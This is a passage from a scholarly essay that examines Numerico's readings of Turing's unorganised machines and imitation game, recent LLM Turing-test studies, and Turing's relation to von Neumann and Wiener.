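2. A table of instructions fully determines the identity of a Turing machine. An unorganised machine begins with an incomplete table or random connections, and acquires its identity from a trainer.
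3. The universal machine was universal from the start and ignored its surroundings. In 1948 universality became a goal of training, and Turing wanted initiative as well.
4. The machine of 1936 replaced a person doing calculations, whereas the unorganised machine took the brain as its model.

The claim about 1939 is sound as far as it goes, but Numerico treats Turing's position that year as a change of mind. *The New Machine* traces a "rethinking" from then onwards. According to *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Gödel made a related mistake when he accused Turing of a philosophical error, because he wrongly assumed that the 1936 paper tried to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. If Turing never held that view in 1936, he had nothing to retract in 1939. This supports Numerico's conclusion but weakens her account of how Turing's thinking changed.

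Her point about training is true of a P-type machine when it starts, but once training has filled all the blanks, the machine has a complete table like any other Turing machine. Nobody wrote the table in advance, which was a real novelty, but where a table comes from does not determine what kind of machine follows it. The A-type is even less of a problem for the computational view, because it behaves deterministically once it has been randomly wired. A universal machine can keep the states of the N units on its tape, apply the formula to each in turn and so reproduce everything the network does.

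Turing hoped to model unorganised machines on electronic computers as soon as some were running. He could also program the "teaching policies" into the computer, then return later as a kind of "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. Numerico calls the trainer's external presence fundamental, but in this plan a program does the training.

Turing thought of an infant's cortex as an unorganised machine that training could organise, with universality as the goal. If successful training can produce a universal machine, then a machine of the 1936 kind is one possible outcome of education, so the two kinds of machine are compatible.

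### Simulation and model

The evidence most awkward for Numerico is a passage in the 1948 report that she herself discusses. Turing called the brain a continuous machine and the computer a discrete one, which moves in jumps between separate states. But he saw no reason why brains could not have been discrete too, without any change in their essential properties. They were not discrete only because discreteness served no purpose in nature. It follows that a discrete machine could imitate a brain without losing anything essential.

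Numerico replies by distinguishing simulation from modelling. A computer might produce the same answers as a brain without having the same causes at work inside it, and it would then be "cheating". She takes the distinction from the mathematician Giuseppe Longo's *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002), which she cites in its English version. Longo says that modelling a system means implementing the laws that govern it, while imitating it only means producing output that an observer cannot tell apart from the real thing.

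Longo supports this with an argument from mathematics. Consider the rule

xₙ₊₁ = k·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With k = 4, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead after eight steps to about 0.45 and 0.72 respectively. A computer that starts twice from 0.300 will follow the same path both times. Nobody can restart a physical system so exactly, because every measurement leaves a small uncertainty, and in a sensitive system a small difference at the start soon grows. An observer can therefore tell which system is the computer by restarting both. Longo holds that Turing understood the difference between imitating and modelling, since by 1952 he had published a true mathematical model of how patterns form in living tissue.

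The distinction is a good one, because a computer's ability to reproduce the brain's behaviour does not show that the brain works like a computer. But Longo argues mainly from Turing's papers of 1950 and 1952, and Numerico applies his conclusion to 1948, where Turing's vocabulary does not fit it. Copeland and Proudfoot quote Turing calling the A-type "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons. He also used the word "model" for what a programmed computer does, telling the cybernetician Ross Ashby in a letter that the ACE could serve as a "model of any other machine" if it remembered suitable instructions.

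A deeper problem is that the unorganised machines are discrete too, since their units are either 0 or 1 and change only when the clock ticks. If being discrete prevents a computer from modelling the brain, it also prevents an unorganised machine from doing so. Numerico therefore cannot use Longo's argument against the computer and then present the unorganised machine as Turing's way of reproducing human intelligence. She could appeal instead to the structural likeness between a network and the cortex, but a network can have that structure and still be computing in the sense of Turing's 1936 paper.

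Her evidence does support the narrower claim that Turing did not think a programmer could produce intelligence by writing out a complete set of instructions in advance, and that he expected much of it to come from learning, chance and mistakes. Turing does not deny anywhere in the 1948 report that the result would be a computation.

### Connectionism

Copeland and Proudfoot instead see unorganised machines as an anticipation of connectionism, the approach to intelligence that relies on networks of simple, neuron-like units. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of two-state neurons in 1943, but said little about learning. Copeland and Proudfoot find no earlier source for Turing's idea of training a random network to compute a chosen function.

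Turing's machines resemble later neural networks only in part. Their connections have no weights, the adjustable strengths that let a network improve by small steps, so changing a setting in a B-type is all or nothing. Turing also had no algorithm for training a B-type, though he saw that finding such algorithms was a central problem. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the term "connectionist", seems never to have heard of Turing's machines, so Turing anticipated the field without influencing it.

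Copeland and Proudfoot see no break with computation here. They point out that Turing called the brain a "digital computing machine" in 1947 and used the term for many designs besides the standard computer. A trained network would be one of them. Numerico mentions their interpretation but prefers to call such networks "new machines", only loosely comparable with earlier ones, because of how freely they are constructed, how their surroundings influence them and how they learn.

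Numerico makes Turing's machines look so new partly by combining features of different ones. The A-type and B-type networks resemble the brain, while pleasure, pain and the incomplete table belong to the P-type, which Copeland and Proudfoot classify as a modified Turing machine. No machine in Turing's report has all of these features. The one he succeeded in training was a P-type with a tape, the closest of them all to his 1936 machine.

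## The imitation game, and Turing between cybernetics and artificial intelligence

### The rules of the game

Two years after his report on unorganised machines, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. In the first version, which involves no machine, a man (A) and a woman (B) answer questions from an interrogator (C), of either sex, in another room. C knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C. Both type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C cannot go by their voices. B can say that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because A can say the same.

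A machine then takes A's place, and Turing asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as before. The man-woman game therefore sets the score the machine has to match. If men fooled interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine would also need to fool them in about 30. Hodges called the man-woman game a red herring, but Copeland points out in his 2004 introduction to the paper that the scoring depends on it.

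Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. If the machine replaces A and nothing else changes, it has to pass for a woman, and some commentators have taken this to be the test. But a few pages later, a man plays B. In 1951 Turing described the aim as imitating a brain, and in 1952 he had the machine pretend to be a man. Copeland concludes that Turing probably never meant the machine to impersonate a woman, and the later statements make that the better reading.

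The sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. The mistake is probably deliberate, since a machine that added quickly and perfectly would be easy to identify. An online copy of the Italian translation of Turing's paper, from Somenzi and Cordeschi's anthology, has the correct sum, 105721, so its readers would not see the mistake.

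Turing allowed only digital computers as the machines in the game. He justified this by their universality, which let him reduce his question to whether a single computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play A's part well.

Turing had already described a simpler game at the end of the 1948 report, in which a chess player has to tell whether the opponent is another person or someone working through a chess program by hand. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) explains that chess suited this purpose because players can send their moves as text. It also argues that the game works in reverse, as a test of whether a person can behave like a machine.

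### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He measured capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of binary digits it can store. The Manchester computer had about 165,000, so he expected roughly 6,000 times as much, or 125 megabytes in modern units. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of this forecast, not of the test's criterion.

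In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a three-party game with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. When told to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73 per cent of games and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Without the persona, both models' scores dropped sharply.

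Judges therefore identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's 70 per cent. He was right that computers would reach this level, but he expected it about twenty-five years too soon and on much smaller machines. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one binary digit each it would need about four hundred times the storage he predicted. Turing's criterion compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, who would have to fool interrogators almost three times in four to do as well as GPT-4.5.

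Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that a model would fail in Finnish, which has far less training text than English. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for the role. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so small a sample, the judges' true success rate could be as high as about two thirds, but even that would be within Turing's forecast. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

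### Numerico's readings of the game

Judging by its table of contents, the 2005 book treats the game as one topic among many and places it after the training experiments. The 1950 paper supports this order, since Turing proposes learning as the way to reach the goal the game sets. In the last section he suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He adds that he has taught one such "child-machine" a few things, and Copeland thinks he was probably referring to the experiments of 1948.

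In her 2010 article, Numerico finds the 1950 paper "much more cautious" than the report, because Turing had to justify every sentence in a leading journal, while in the report he could work from hints. The paper's restriction to digital computers fits her description, but its forecast, with a date and a percentage, is hardly cautious. Turing defended printing the forecast by arguing that conjectures suggest useful lines of research. Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered the paper as propaganda that Turing wrote quickly and read aloud with a smile, sometimes a giggle.

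The same article uses "cheating" to describe a computer that only simulates a brain, and it extends the charge to the test, where the machine merely has to convince a jury of non-experts. Turing's rules do reward deception, but only about identity. A machine that gives a wrong sum on purpose conceals an ability it has in order to hide that it is a machine. It doesn't follow that the machine is faking intelligence when it talks about sonnets. Numerico's word covers both kinds of pretence, although faking intelligence is not part of the rules.

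In a more personal 2012 article in l'Unità, Numerico associates the effort to fit the machine into human company with Turing's sense of his own emotional, cognitive and sexual difference. She suggests that he was perhaps also asking whether "normal" people might accept him as one of them if he kept up the dialogue, and writes that for him the answer was no. This reading fits Turing's remark in the 1950 paper that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, and his choice to hide the players' bodies so that only their answers would count. But a player wins his game by passing for someone else, whereas Numerico hopes for a society that welcomes people who are different. She offers the idea only as an association, and no statement by Turing supports it as an account of his motives.

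In her article in the philosophy journal *Paradigmi*, dated 2015, Numerico shifts the emphasis to the interrogator. According to the abstract, she interprets the test as showing that interaction is central to the "social attribution of intelligence to machines". This is her most interesting reading, but it is in tension with the one from 2010. If people attribute intelligence to a machine on the basis of a conversation, the machine has not cheated, whatever is going on inside it. She could keep both claims by distinguishing the grounds for calling a machine "intelligent" from an explanation of how a brain works.

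### Definition, sufficient condition or social judgement

Many writers have taken the test as a definition of thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy did so in 1956, and so later did the philosopher Ned Block and Hodges, who called it an "operational definition", meaning one that defines a thing by a procedure for detecting it. Turing gave this reading some encouragement when he proposed to replace the original question with the new one and called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the new question completely replaces the old one, "thinking" can only mean passing the test.

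Yet Turing introduced the game "instead of attempting such a definition" and called it a criterion. He also raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would fail the test and still think, which would be impossible if thinking meant passing. He called the objection "very strong" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. That reply makes sense if passing is enough for thinking but not required for it. Turrini accordingly reads Turing as trying to give only a sufficient condition, and Copeland holds that passing is arguably sufficient and certainly not necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, since anyone who does so is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so.

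Shannon and McCarthy object to treating the test even as a sufficient condition for thinking. A machine with a table of every possible conversation of a given length, and a sensible reply at each point, would pass by looking up answers, but few people would say that it thinks. The table would be finite, but if an interrogator had just a thousand possible questions at each of ten turns, there would already be 10³⁰ sequences of questions. Copeland answers that the objection works only in an imaginary world where a computer can store and search such a table in reasonable time, and that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the real one. This answer succeeds against the table example but leaves open whether a more compact method, which a real computer could run, might also produce good conversation without thought.

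The best evidence for Numerico's social reading is Turing's 1948 report, where he wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as much as on the thing itself. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But he also called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by an opinion poll. He evidently thought that people's judgements matter when they have questioned the machine and might have caught it out. This is a narrower view than the view that intelligence is whatever society says it is.

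Segersven and Henttonen reach a position close to Numerico's by experiment. They use the test to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, so the result depends on the judges as well as the machine. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. On this view, a successful game shows only that a machine can pass with one community of judges. That weakens the test as a general criterion of thinking, whether or not Turing intended it as one.

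### Turing, von Neumann and Wiener

In her abstract of the book, Numerico placed Turing in neither cybernetics nor artificial intelligence, though people in both fields claimed him. Her 2010 article gives the fullest public argument about his relation to cybernetics. In it, she compares three works from 1948 and finds a "confluence" of ideas about a new kind of machine.

| | Turing | Von Neumann | Wiener |
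|---|---|---|---|
| Work | "Intelligent Machinery" | Lecture on the theory of automata | *Cybernetics* |
| Aim | A machine that performs tasks thought to need human intelligence | A machine that builds others at least as complex as itself | Machines that communicate with people, with each other and with their surroundings |
| Mistakes | Useful in learning | Unavoidable, so the machine must tolerate them | A basis for correcting later behaviour |
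| Organisation comes from | A trainer | The machine's own description and parts | Feedback |

In his lecture at the Hixon Symposium, a conference on the brain and behaviour, in September 1948, von Neumann complained that formal logic deals in "rigid, all-or-none concepts". A logician can ignore the length of a proof, but in a machine each step takes time and may fail. If an operation fails once in a million times, a chain of a million operations will run without a fault only about 37 per cent of the time. He wanted a logic that took account of the length of the chain and allowed for such failures. He observed that living things limit the effects of a fault and carry on, whereas engineers made faults as conspicuous as possible so they could find and remove them.

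Von Neumann also extended Turing's universal machine, which only prints symbols, to one that reads a description of a machine and builds it. To reproduce, this machine follows its own description to build a copy of itself, then duplicates the description and puts it inside the copy, so that the copy can reproduce too. He believed that automata below a certain level of complexity could produce only simpler ones, while those above it could sustain or even increase their complexity.

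Wiener treated control as a form of communication, in which the sender of a message checks whether the receiver has carried it out. Feedback means adjusting future conduct in light of past performance. Numerico (2021) explains in *A genealogy of the ambiguous use of digital memory in machine learning* that Wiener distinguished simple feedback, which corrects a particular movement, from a higher kind that changes a system's general method and so counts as learning. He had developed the idea while designing devices to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners. His machines therefore had a wartime source, as Numerico thinks Turing's did.

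Wiener and von Neumann disagreed about whether to begin with the human nervous system. In late 1946 von Neumann wrote to Wiener that it was too complex to imitate and that they should turn to simpler organisms. Wiener was more confident that feedback and communication could reproduce at least some of what nerves do. Turing later took an approach rather like von Neumann's. In February 1951 he wrote to the biologist J. Z. Young that he was working on the mathematics of embryos because it was "yielding more easily to treatment" than the brain, and that he hoped it would show what brain structures were possible. Numerico cites this letter as evidence that the three research programmes were converging. The letter does bring Turing closer to von Neumann, but on a question where von Neumann and Wiener disagreed.

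### A convergence around 1948?

Numerico thinks the new ideas were "in the air" and does not claim that the three men borrowed from one another, though they had some contact. But 1948 is mainly the year they presented their work. Wiener's joint article on purpose dates from 1943, von Neumann began his theory of automata in 1946, and Turing gave his London lecture on computers and learning in February 1947.

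Turing had a few contacts with the cyberneticians. He and von Neumann had known each other at Princeton, and Wiener recalled in the introduction to *Cybernetics* that he had discussed its fundamental ideas with Turing during a visit to England in the spring of 1947. Turing was already interested in learning machines, since his lecture came before that visit. But the conversation makes it harder to treat his 1948 report as wholly independent. Numerico writes that Turing had no group with which to discuss his ideas, apart from his "sporadic" attendance at the Ratio Club. The club began meeting only in 1949, too late to have influenced the report, and his attendance shows little more than that he found cyberneticians worth talking to.

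Von Neumann and Wiener had both learned from Turing, which explains much of the agreement more simply. Von Neumann based his self-reproducing automaton on the universal machine, and Wiener wrote that, "following Turing", he could use the logic of machines to throw light on human logic. All three therefore started from the logic of 1936, which Numerico thinks they were moving away from. They were all dissatisfied with it, since each wanted to bring time, error or the outside world into the theory of machines. But the word "organisation", which she uses to connect them, means the result of training in Turing's case and something close to complexity in von Neumann's.

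Numerico also calls 1948 the start of a second revolution in computing, "much more important" than the first calculating machine project of 1945. This is hard to defend for Turing's part in it, because few people could have read his report in the next twenty years.

The claim that Turing belonged to neither cybernetics nor artificial intelligence is more convincing than the claim of convergence. At the end of the 1950 paper he recommended trying two approaches to machine intelligence: starting with an abstract activity such as chess, and giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English. Rodney Brooks, who built robots that learn by moving about in the world, complained that artificial intelligence had long neglected the second approach, which is also closer to Wiener's interest in how machines respond to their surroundings. Both movements could therefore find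 their own programme in Turing's work, though neither adopted all of his.

Part of the reason is that artificial intelligence got its name only after Turing's death, so he could not have joined it or declined to. Numerico allows for this in her abstract, where she writes that his position did not have enough time to develop. In her later work she places him nearer to cybernetics, writing in the *Paradigmi* abstract that he shared von Neumann's interest in cybernetic research on communication.

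In the 2021 article, Numerico extends this history to machine learning and is more critical of its founders, including Turing. She argues that they assumed a machine with enough storage could reproduce human memory, and that using the word "memory" for both people and machines has hidden the human choices about what to record and how to classify it. In the 1950 paper, Turing mostly called the computer's memory the "store", but the Italian translation uses *memoria*.
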